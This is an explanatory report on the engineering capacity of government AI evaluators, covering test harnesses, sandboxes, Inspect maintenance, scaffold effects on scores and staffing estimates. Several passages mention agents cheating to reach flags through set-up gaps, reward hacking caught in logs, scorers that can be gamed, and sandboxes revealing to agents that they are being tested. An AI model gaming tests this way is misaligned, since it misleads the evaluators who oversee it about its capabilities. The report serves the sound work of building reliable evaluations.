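# Do government AI evaluators have enough engineers to test frontier models?

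## What do government AI evaluators do, and why would they need engineers?

A state evaluator is a government body that tests AI models itself or has others test them. Most of this work is on frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Governments want to know what such a model could help someone do, especially in hacking and in making biological or chemical weapons, and how well the developer's safeguards withstand a determined user. The best-known state evaluators belong to the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

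### The evaluators

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. UK AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after their release. Its research topics include cyber misuse, safeguards, and whether a model could copy itself or manipulate people. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for UK AISI's cyber team, gives the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as an example of the team's work. UK AISI has also measured the hacking ability of two Chinese models,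 GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* dates its founding to 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report calls the center CAISI from here on.

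NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center a mandate to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that the developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST lists tests of several DeepSeek models and of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, another Chinese company, as well as joint exercises with UK AISI. It is harder to tell how much the center is doing now. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report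 carried by ABC News, states that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. NIST is still taking comments, until February 2027, on the center's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from using AI.

The EU AI Office is both a regulator and an evaluator. The European Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the sole authority supervising providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Three weeks later, it sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).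 It is unclear whether the Office has tested a model itself. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, the Office sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk (the AI Act's category for models that could cause large-scale damage), so at that point it was still gathering views on method.

These bodies also meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network took its present name in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

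### From questions to tasks

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions. An evaluator worried about biology might ask why a certain laboratory procedure keeps failing and what to change. The model answers in a paragraph, which a second model grades against a rubric written by a biologist, and people check a sample of the grades. The software is simple, consisting of a file of questions, a program that sends them out, and a grader. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI explained its use of such automated tests and warned that they do not mirror how people use a model in practice.

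They are also a poor guide to what a model can do beyond answering questions. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. To test one, an evaluator has to provide a task and an environment to do it in. UK AISI has made heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find a "flag", usually a short string of characters, inside a target computer system.

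Suppose the flag sits in a protected file on a badly configured server. The evaluator starts two machines in a sandbox, the server and one for the agent to work from. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can run code without reaching other systems. The model receives its instructions and a list of tools. It writes a command, a program executes the command on the agent's machine, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes another command. This can continue for hundreds of rounds, until the agent submits the flag or exhausts its token budget, the cap on how much text the model may process and produce in one attempt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) A scoring program then checks the submitted string against the right one. For harder tests, evaluators replace the single server with a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines.

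A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the code around the model that makes it an agent, including the prompts, the tools, some form of memory and the loop that decides the next step. The test harness is all the software that gives an agent its tasks, runs it, records what it does and scores the result. It includes the scaffold, though many writers use "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a framework that it built and made freely available. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes now use Inspect too.

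A working harness is not yet a good test, because a model's score depends on how well the evaluator has set it up to perform. Elicitation is the work of drawing out the best performance a model is capable of, so that a test does not understate it. UK AISI listed five methods:

- rewriting the prompts;
- adjusting settings such as temperature, which governs how predictable the model's output is;
- training the model further on similar tasks;
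- getting around its safeguards;
- improving the scaffold.

Some of these need the developer's cooperation. Others need only time and skill.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so an evaluator can run it without asking the developer, Z.ai. The evaluator then has to supply the computers and keep the model running on them, which the developer does when an evaluator tests a closed model over the internet.

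### Who does the work

UK AISI distinguishes fairly clearly between research scientists and research engineers in its recent job advertisements. In its 2026 *Misuse Red Team* notice, research scientists lead a project's technical direction, which means "picking the questions, designing the experiments, and owning the conclusions". Research engineers lead execution. They are responsible for "building the systems and code that make those experiments possible at scale", and for making them reliable, fast and reproducible.

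Software engineers, often called platform or infrastructure engineers by other employers, maintain the systems that all the research teams share. AISI's *Software Engineer* advertisement is for a post in Core Technology, the group that maintains Inspect, along with the systems for running tests in bulk and the platform that hosts open-weight models. A new recruit might extend the sandbox software or get a new type of model running on the platform. The listed duties include helping during live tests of frontier models by fixing Inspect when a change to the developer's programming interface breaks it. Tests before release usually have a deadline, so such faults leave less time for testing.

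Despite its title, the job in UK AISI's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advertisement is mostly about protecting the systems that everyone else uses. The engineer controls who and what can log in, looks for ways to attack a new testing pipeline before someone else does, and builds alarms for when something goes wrong. UK AISI wants a good software engineer and does not require a career in security.

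Subject experts supply knowledge that none of these people have. In 2026, UK AISI advertised for a virologist, who need not be a machine-learning researcher, to help design and interpret biology tests. The duties listed in the job notice, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, include spotting where a model's output is "scientifically meaningful versus merely plausible-sounding".

Research and engineering roles overlap in practice. UK AISI lets people on its misuse team move between the two, and its *Research Engineer* post on the Societal Impacts team includes helping to design experiments as well as building them. CAISI mixes the roles further. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, one team there assesses frontier models, writes briefings for officials and builds the infrastructure for "large-scale, quick-turnaround, high-signal evaluations". Job titles are therefore a poor guide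 to who can build an evaluation harness. Below, "engineer" means anyone who builds and maintains evaluation software and infrastructure, whatever their job title, and an evaluator's "engineering capacity" means the number, skill and available time of its engineers.

### The claim, and why a shortage could go unnoticed

People who worry about engineering capacity think it limits what governments can find out about AI. A testable version of this claim is that more engineers would improve or increase a state evaluator's findings more than extra money, computing power, legal authority or access to models would. Findings improve when they describe more accurately what a model can do, and they increase when the evaluator covers more models or more kinds of risk in the same time.

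If a lack of engineers is what limits testing, two evaluators with the same access to the same model should get different results when one has a better harness. Evaluators should delay or drop tests even when the model and computers are available, and new engineers should increase output within a year or so. If the claim is wrong, engineers should spend their time waiting for developers to grant access or for computers to become free, and careful work on scaffolds should barely change the scores.

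A shortage of engineers is hard to separate from a shortage of money, because engineers cost money. An evaluator is short of engineers if funded posts stay empty or the people in them lack the skills, and short of money if suitable people would come but the budget cannot pay them. The claim is also about the next few hires, so the relevant question is whether ten more engineers would do more good than ten extra days with an unreleased model. The fact that an evaluator with no engineers could test very little doesn't answer it.

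In the autumn of 2026, restricted access and engineering work both delayed UK AISI's testing. By Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. More engineers would not have shortened that wait. In the same weeks, UK AISI was resuming dangerous cyber tests that it had paused to strengthen its security, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). That delay was largely due to engineering work.

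Outsiders heard about both of those interruptions, but an ordinary shortage of engineers is much harder to see because a published score does not show the work behind it. If a model solves four of twenty hacking tasks, it may be weak. But it could also get that score because a tool in the scaffold kept returning an error that nobody looked into, the token budget ran out on the long tasks, or the one person who could have written a better prompt was busy with another model. Faults like these mostly lower scores, which makes the model look safer than it is, but some raise them. For example, an agent may cheat by reaching the flag through a gap in the set-up, and catching this takes someone with time to read the logs.

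Early on, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to bring out anything near the best that a well-motivated user could get from a model, and that it had to decide how much elicitation each model deserved in the time available. At the time, it planned to test in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days and give low confidence that the result was the model's best. A worrying result would trigger one to two weeks of tests with elicitation by hand, followed if necessary by several weeks of work with outside experts and human volunteers. Readers may not be able to tell whether a score came from the quick tests or the long ones unless the evaluator says so, and they will see no score for a test that nobody had time to build.

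There are some checks on a government's test results. UK AISI has asked developers to share their internal test results so that it can calibrate its own, and a large gap between the two should prompt questions. Any competent outside group can also repeat a test on an open-weight model. But comparison with a developer's results helps only if the developer tried harder than the government did, and outsiders cannot repeat a test on a closed model before its release, when the government's privileged access matters most.

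## What has to be built and maintained to test an AI agent?

On 18 June 2026, UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, an open guide to the software and working methods behind its tests. Inspect, the free framework in which it writes those tests, had been public for two years by then, but running Inspect at scale takes a good deal of other software. AISI described much of this supporting work as invisible, rarely documented and "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". The Playbook divides the whole into five layers:

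- Evaluate, the framework for writing and scoring tests;
- Isolate, the sandboxes in which an agent's code runs;
- Connect, the link between researchers and the companies whose models they call;
- Run, the platform that gives researchers their machines, data and computing power;
- Scale, the means of hosting the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer.

Official guidance on building the infrastructure for testing agents is scattered. NAAIMES (2026), the International Network's best-practice guide, leaves scaffold design and sandbox configuration to other documents, including one from NIST and one from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents.

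A hypothetical test can illustrate what each layer does. It has thirty hacking challenges, and in each one an agent must find a flag on a misconfigured server. The evaluator gives the model ten tries at each challenge, for 300 runs in all.

### Evaluate: writing the test

Someone first has to design the challenges. A security specialist chooses a weakness, such as a password left in a backup file, and an engineer builds a server that has it. The engineer also needs to confirm that the challenge can be solved. If a software update accidentally removes the weakness, every model will fail regardless of its ability.

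Teams often used to rewrite the set-up code for each new hacking benchmark, including the sandboxes, the connections to models and the scripts that start the runs. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, an add-on to Inspect, reduces this to two configuration files, one for the evaluation and one for the machines it needs. It also makes variants of a challenge easier to produce, such as one with a different prompt.

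Inspect turns the challenges into a test. Its basic unit is a task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation. The dataset has one row for each challenge, with the instructions for the model and the correct flag. The solver produces an answer. For a quiz, it can be a single call to the model, but for a hacking challenge it is an agent with tools, such as those for running commands and Python code. The scorer compares the answer with the flag. The task also names a sandbox and can set limits on messages, tokens, time or cost. UK AISI's introductory example of a hacking test is only about twenty lines long, because Inspect has ready-made versions of all these parts.

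The ready-made agent runs a loop. In simplified form it looks like this:

```
messages = [instructions, challenge]
attempts = 0
while within the limits on messages, tokens and time:
    reply = call_model(messages, tools)
    add reply to messages
    if reply submits an answer:
        attempts = attempts + 1
        if answer is correct or attempts == 3: stop
        add "wrong, keep trying" to messages
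    for each tool call in reply:
        output = run the call in the sandbox
        add output to messages, cut to a maximum length
score = scorer(last answer, flag)
```

The model receives the whole list of messages in every round, and the list keeps growing. On a long challenge, it eventually exceeds the model's context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The scaffold then has to shorten the list, usually by summarising or deleting old messages, which engineers call compaction. This can remove information the agent still needs, such as a password it found an hour earlier.

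Most lines of this loop can go wrong without stopping the test. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), the public list of changes to Inspect, includes many examples. Until May 2026, the general setting for how much a model should reason before answering had no effect on several Claude and Gemini models, and Inspect gave no warning. An evaluator who turned it up to measure those models at their best would have measured their ordinary performance and reported it as their best. In October, UK AISI fixed a fault that repeated the task prompt when Inspect used one form of compaction.

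Scorers have accepted wrong answers and rejected answers that might have been right. One numerical scorer accepted 25 when the right answer was 5. Inspect marked an answer wrong when it could not parse the grading model's verdict, until a change in July 2026 left such answers unscored. Scores can also be wrong when the scorer works as intended. In Inspect's standard scorer for free-form answers, the model under test grades its own work unless the evaluator names another grader. The flag scorer checks only that the flag appears in the submitted answer, so an agent could pass by submitting every string it found.

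### Isolate: giving the agent somewhere to work

The agent's commands are untrusted code, so the evaluator needs an isolated place, or sandbox, to run them. Inspect can use Docker containers, which start quickly and share the host computer's operating system, or Kubernetes, which manages containers across many computers. It can also use full virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host more strongly but take more effort to run. UK AISI built its sandboxing toolkit so that a senior official and a technical lead can match the protection to the risk of each test.

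An engineer has to describe every machine in the sandbox, install the programs the agent needs, decide which network connections to allow, and restore everything to its original state before the next run. With two machines per run, our example needs 600 fresh machines.

A sandbox that is too loose may let an agent reach other systems. A broken one spoils the measurement, because the agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a missing hacking program or a command that times out on an overloaded host. A sandbox may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested. In 2026 UK AISI moved some backup files that Inspect had been leaving where agents could see them, since the files showed that someone was saving the agent's progress.

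### Connect: calling the model

When the loop calls a closed model, the request goes over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model. UK AISI routes its researchers' calls to providers through its own software so that it can audit them and control their cost. Auditing matters most when the model is unreleased and the evaluator must be able to show who used it and for what.

Running out of credit with a model provider can interrupt a test. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models, using a public benchmark of general-assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. Starace, an independent researcher, twice ran out of credit with Anthropic during the tests. Anthropic's servers rejected 1,446 attempts, and Starace had to set aside 156 log files and run the affected parts again.

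The connection can also change what the evaluator is measuring. Anthropic's newer models have an option that passes a refused request to a fallback model. UK AISI's Inspect has logged these switches since June 2026. Without such a record, an evaluator who had turned on the option could publish a score for one model that partly reflected another model's answers. Token counts need similar care. Until July, Inspect left Gemini's reasoning out of its output token count but included reasoning by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

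### Run and Scale: doing it three hundred times

Researchers start the runs from a shared platform. Out of 300 runs, some will crash because a provider is busy or a machine runs out of memory. The harness has to restart those runs but not the ones where the model gave a wrong answer, since extra tries would inflate the score. Starace wrote a separate script to tell the two apart. Crashes in long runs lose more work, and Inspect could not save an agent's progress and resume from the middle until June 2026.

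The platform also holds data that UK AISI needs to protect. In July 2026 AISI's engineers published an exercise in which they used frontier models to look for mistakes AISI had made in configuring the platform. Its security engineers try to make safe settings the default, so that researchers do not have to choose them each time.

An evaluator needs the Scale layer only when it hosts an open-weight model itself. The largest of these models do not fit on one machine. *Distributed vLLM Inference*, a tutorial for users of the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, shows how to spread a model over several machines with two free programs, vLLM and Ray. Local hosting can also introduce errors. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed a fault in how Inspect ran open-weight models through one popular software library. It noted that simultaneous requests could all use the model and settings of the first. Someone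 comparing two models at once could therefore have tested the same one twice.

### From logs to a published score

Inspect writes a log of each run, and researchers can page through the messages, tool calls and scores in a viewer. Reading the logs is slow, but it is the main defence against the errors above. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, review logs by hand. They check that a frontier model or a person can complete the tasks. They also look for broken tools, which lower scores, and for reward hacking, in which a model earns points without doing what the test was meant to measure. When an agent solves no tasks, contributors must check the logs for obvious faults they can fix.

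This works only if the log is complete. In late October 2026, UK AISI fixed a fault that let an agent's commands bypass the recording. Starace's set-up did not keep the models' reasoning, so when a provider's content filter ended 28 attempts, nobody could tell from the logs what had triggered the filter.

The evaluator then has to decide which runs count. Counting a crashed run as a failure understates the model's ability if the harness caused the crash. Leaving it out can overstate that ability if crashes are more common on hard challenges, where runs are longer. A careful evaluator calculates the score both ways and reports the difference. The evaluator can then publish the score, along with the scaffold and limits used to produce it.

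### What needs building once and what keeps breaking

UK AISI built the five layers over two years, and much of that work does not need repeating. A sandbox system and the software that audits model calls can each serve hundreds of tests. But upkeep continues for as long as the evaluator tests new models. Between 20 March and 31 October 2026, Inspect went from version 0.3.200 to version 0.3.287, or about one release every two and a half days. Many of those releases added features or improved the log viewer, and a project with more engineers will release more often, so the pace is only an indirect measure of upkeep. Still, a large share of the changelog entries are repairs, and many of those respond to changes that other companies made.

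The most visible changes are to model interfaces. In one October release, UK AISI repaired requests to Perplexity, which had moved a model to a new interface, and restored compatibility with a new version of Anthropic's client library, the code that programs use to reach its models. A week later it did the same for a new version of OpenAI's library. Unreleased models are especially awkward for a state evaluator because the harness may lack basic information about them, such as how much text they can take in or which settings they accept. Since July, Inspect has treated an unknown Gemini model as similar to the latest known one. On 31 October, UK AISI fixed an error that had stopped unrecognised Claude models when an agent's tools changed partway through a run.

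Tool formats change too. In April 2026 UK AISI renamed the argument that carries the command in Inspect's command-line tool, so code that relied on the old name had to change. On 30 May it made Inspect discard a type of tool that OpenAI's coding agent used, and a day later it added proper support for that type. A harness also relies on other people's programs, called dependencies. Inspect dropped support for Python 3.10 in October, so anyone still using that version had to upgrade Python or stay on an older Inspect.

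Evaluators have a reason to stay on an older version, because upgrades can change scores. One October update altered the order of text and images in some prompts, and UK AISI warned that results "may shift on rerun". To compare a new model with last year's, an evaluator must either keep the old harness, which may not work with the new model, or upgrade and run last year's model again. Rerunning the old model takes computing time and is possible only if the provider still offers it.

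Abbas and colleagues repeat their manual checks whenever someone updates a test, which they call a substantial burden. They also run each newly added benchmark on some of its questions to see whether the scores fall within 5% of the original results. Larger gaps are fairly common because benchmark publishers often omit settings such as temperature, and someone then has to find out whether the new code or a missing setting caused the gap.

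Repairs don't help when a benchmark has become too easy. In Starace's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 correctly answered all ten of the harder questions with attached documents using the most basic scaffold, so evaluators can no longer use those questions to tell whether another scaffold or a newer model is better. The answers in that part of the benchmark are also public, so models may have learned some of them in training. When a hacking test becomes too easy, the security specialist and the engineer have to build new challenges, starting again from an empty server.

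### Two defects in one study

Starace's study gives an example of this upkeep by a single user of Inspect. The first defect involved Gemini's built-in web search. Google's interface originally did not allow a request to combine that search with an evaluator's own tools. Google lifted the restriction for its Gemini 3 models in March 2026, but version 0.3.217 of Inspect, released on 3 May, still blocked such requests with an error. The comparison required every model to have the same kinds of tools, so Starace edited Inspect's code in two places, to send the new setting to Google and to remove the block. A test question that had previously failed then ran to the end, and the model answered it correctly.

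UK AISI lists support for the combination in version 0.3.218, released three days after the version Starace was using. But Starace found that the new setting was still missing in 0.3.219. Either way, the feature reached Inspect's users at least five weeks after Google made it possible.

The second defect appeared in the middle of the main run, and it took several programs to produce it:

1. Inspect shortened a long conversation and removed earlier messages that contained web addresses.
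2. The model tried to open one of those addresses, and Anthropic's interface returned a new error code for an address that was no longer in the conversation.
3. Anthropic's client library had a fixed list of permitted codes. The new one was not on it, so the library could not read the reply properly.
4. The malformed reply went back to Anthropic as part of the next request. Anthropic's interface rejected the request, and the attempt ended.

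Starace repaired this by adding the missing code to the list in two files, and tested the repair on four attempts that had crashed. Typing the change must have taken minutes, so most of the work was presumably tracing the fault. The repair was incomplete, because Anthropic's interface kept returning the error and some agents then stopped when they received it. This left 314 attempts unusable, all from Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.7 with one scaffold scored 70% with failed attempts counted as wrong and 84% with the affected attempts excluded.

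Both repairs existed only in Starace's own copies of the software. Upgrading Inspect erases the first and upgrading Anthropic's library erases the second, so someone has to remember to reapply them. UK AISI is better placed than most evaluators to handle this because its engineers can add a repair to Inspect for everyone. But they can't change a provider's interface, and they have little time to find a fault that begins halfway through a two-week test.

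### What the work costs in labour

Few organisations publish how much staff time this work takes. UK AISI says that building its technical stack took two years, but not how many engineers worked on it, so the total effort could have been six person-years or sixty. Research teams still need their own engineers even with the shared platform. According to AISI's *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio* advertisement, its chemical and biological team is building a small engineering group to maintain the tools and infrastructure that its researchers share.

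METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested in its paper on "time horizons", according to Starace. The paper, which first appeared in March 2025, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR did less tuning for the other models, but still treats its results as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do. The two to three engineer-weeks cover only tuning, by people who already had a working harness and a set of tasks.

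The closest thing to a figure for the work of building tests comes from the volunteer programme behind Inspect Evals. Abbas and colleagues give volunteers five weeks to move a published benchmark into Inspect, with one technical manager for every five to ten engineers. Volunteers presumably work part-time, so five weeks probably overstates the labour for each benchmark. But they start from an existing design, so a new cyber range would take longer.

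Starace's experience suggests that one more study can take fairly little work once the framework exists. A single researcher registered the plan in May 2026, completed 5,907 of 6,255 intended runs, and published the results in June. But the tasks were harmless, the models were already public, and Inspect Evals provided the benchmark and its scorer ready-made. A state evaluator testing an unreleased model's ability to attack networks has none of these advantages.

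The table below uses these figures to give an illustrative budget for testing one new closed model on the thirty hacking challenges. It assumes the evaluator already has a platform like UK AISI's. Only the tuning row is based on a published figure, METR's two to three weeks for two models. The other rows are assumptions, and a real team's budget could easily fall outside the range.

| Illustrative work for one new model | Low estimate (engineer-weeks) | High estimate (engineer-weeks) |
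|---|---|---|
| Connect the model and adapt the harness to it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tune the scaffold | 1 | 1.5 |
| Check the sandboxes and confirm that each challenge is solvable | 0.5 | 1 |
| Run the test and restart crashed attempts | 0.5 | 1 |
| Read logs, trace faults and repeat spoiled runs | 1 | 2 |
| Run two older models again for comparison | 0.5 | 1 |
| Subtotal with existing challenges | 4 | 7.5 |
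| Build ten new challenges to replace ones that are too easy | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 11.5 |

The budget leaves out the security specialists who design the challenges and the people who maintain the platform between tests. It also leaves out biology, safeguards and any other subject a state evaluator might cover. Coding agents could lower the numbers, because they can now do some of the repairs and much of the first reading of logs. UK AISI points Inspect's users to a plugin for using these agents to monitor tests and analyse the results. METR's tuning figure dates from when coding agents were much weaker, so it may now be too high. Harder tests, however, take more work, because their logs are longer and their sandboxes have more parts.

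The number of engineers an evaluator needs depends heavily on how many models are released at once. Between 9 and 28 October 2026, UK AISI added support in Inspect for four models from four developers: Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Terra. Testing all four on the existing challenges would take 16 to 30 engineer-weeks by the estimates above. To finish within a month, an evaluator would need roughly four to seven engineers working on nothing else. With fewer, it would have to skip some models or spend less time on tuning and reading logs.

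## How much does the choice of scaffold change a model's score?

An evaluator short of engineers can reuse its existing scaffold for each new model without tuning it. How much this reduces the test's accuracy depends on how much the scaffold affects a model's score. Researchers have measured this effect in several ways, with results ranging from almost nothing to nearly 50 points on a 100-point scale.

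The scaffold gap is the difference between a model's highest and lowest scores on the same tasks across a set of scaffolds. A model that scores 40%, 46% and 52% with three scaffolds has a gap of 12 percentage points.

A single bad scaffold can produce a large gap between the best and worst scores, because adding a scaffold to the comparison can widen the gap but never narrow it. Luck alone will also produce a gap, because the gap can't be negative and so chance differences don't average out to zero. Suppose three equally good scaffolds each solve half of all tasks on average, and an evaluator tries 50 tasks with each. If the results were independent, the average gap would be about 12 points. Using the same tasks for all three lowers that figure, because hard tasks tend to be hard with every scaffold, but some gap remains.

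### Three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks

Starace's study of GAIA, the benchmark of web research and file-reading tasks, compared three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. Starace used the default version for GAIA in Inspect Evals.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater**, in which the same model takes three roles. It writes a plan, carries the plan out with tools, and then judges whether the answer is ready or needs more work.
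- **Planner-then-executor**, in which the model writes a plan without any tools, and a fresh prompt then gives it the plan to carry out.

Five models tried 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times each with every scaffold. The 5,907 completed runs gave these gaps, in percentage points:

| Model | Level 1, errors count as failures | Level 1, spoiled attempts left out | Level 2, errors count as failures | Level 2, spoiled attempts left out | Level 2, only the two scaffolds with the same tools, spoiled attempts left out |
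|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus on Level 2. It scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The 84% excludes attempts that ended because of the fault in handling Anthropic's new error code. If every attempt that ended in an error counts as a failure, the Planner-Actor-Rater score drops to 70% and the gap to 14 points.

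The real gap is probably between 14 and 28. The fault spoiled no ReAct attempts, so counting the spoiled attempts as failures unfairly lowers the other two scaffolds' scores. Leaving them out inflates those scores if the spoiled attempts involved harder questions.

A bigger problem is that ReAct had different tools. It had a full web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. As Starace acknowledges, any comparison with ReAct measures the tools and the structure of the loop together. The last column of the table compares only the two scaffolds with identical tools, and there the gap for Opus is 1 point, so most of Opus's 28-point gap could come from the tools. That would still matter to an evaluator, since someone has to choose the tools, but the larger gap is poor evidence that elaborate multi-role scaffolds draw out more ability.

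A scaffold's structure seems to matter for some models. With the same tools, Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, while Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater. An evaluator that used only one of these scaffolds for both models would have underestimated one of them.

GPT-5.5's scores barely changed between scaffolds, with gaps of 4 points on Level 1 and 6 on Level 2. The Level 2 gap could be due to chance, because the interval for the direct comparison between its best and worst scaffolds runs from about −2 to 13 points. Starace calls this gap borderline because its 95% interval excludes zero, but that is less informative, since the interval for a quantity that can't be negative will nearly always exclude zero.

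Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, because pilot runs had shown that reasoning costs were unpredictable. A government evaluator looking for a model's best performance would normally turn it on. The gaps between scaffolds might then be smaller, because reasoning could do some of the planning that the more structured scaffolds supply, but the study didn't test this.

### Similar scores at very different costs

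In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller gaps. They gave two models 50 command-line tasks with each of three open-source coding agents, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks, a gap of 2 points. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38%, 46% and 46%, a gap of 8 points.

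With 50 tasks, each task counts for 2 points, and the interval for the 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18. The results are therefore consistent with no scaffold effect, and also with one larger than Starace's lower figure for Opus. Vats and Golev also made the three scaffolds more alike than they would normally be by giving them nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on debugging and testing.

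The scaffolds differed much more in token use. With both models, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. For Qwen, the figures were roughly 1.1 million and 28,000. Some of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose reports only a single total, which for Qwen is around 750 tokens per turn. That looks too low for a program that sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far on every turn. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which report tokens in the same way, differed by less than a factor of two.

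*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) also reports large cost differences. The Princeton-led project used one test harness to run nine models with different scaffolds on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their scores were only two points apart. The two combinations used different models, so the scaffold accounts for only part of the ninefold cost difference.

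Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to compare scaffolds at equal accuracy. In the strongest cases, switching from the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold to one designed for the benchmark cut the cost of reaching the same score by a factor of about 100. They estimate that progress in AI makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of progress. They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark.

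That last finding depends heavily on the scaffolds in the data. Most appear on only one benchmark, and the baseline is a single general-purpose agent that has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that another baseline could have given very different results.

A cheaper scaffold also lets an evaluator afford to run more attempts per task or test more models. If the evaluator caps tokens, a scaffold that wastes them may hit the cap before the agent finishes, and so lower the agent's score.

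### Specialised and general-purpose scaffolds

The largest published score gaps between scaffolds come from the same leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark that tests reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on one that tests fixing real software bugs.

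*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of those gaps on the bug-fixing benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. The paper argues that for long tasks and models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Limiting the claim to models of similar ability makes it much easier to meet, because such models differ little by definition. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a more even result from another coding benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, where the choice of scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

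The 48-point gap shows what can happen when an evaluator reuses a scaffold built for a different kind of task, which is tempting when nobody has time to build a new one. Government evaluators rarely face the choice that produced this gap, because anyone testing an agent's ability to fix software would give it decent tools for editing files.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It has 300 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating records from a set of documents. Programs check the finished files and give partial credit. The researchers tested ten models with seven scaffolds on the 274 tasks without images or other media. The scaffolds included Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models.

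For nine of the ten models, the gap was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, which scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose. Six of the ten models scored lowest with a scaffold called Nanobot. Without Nanobot, the gap for the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shrinks from 6.6 points to 3.3, so an evaluator would have got nearly the same average score for that model with any of the other scaffolds.

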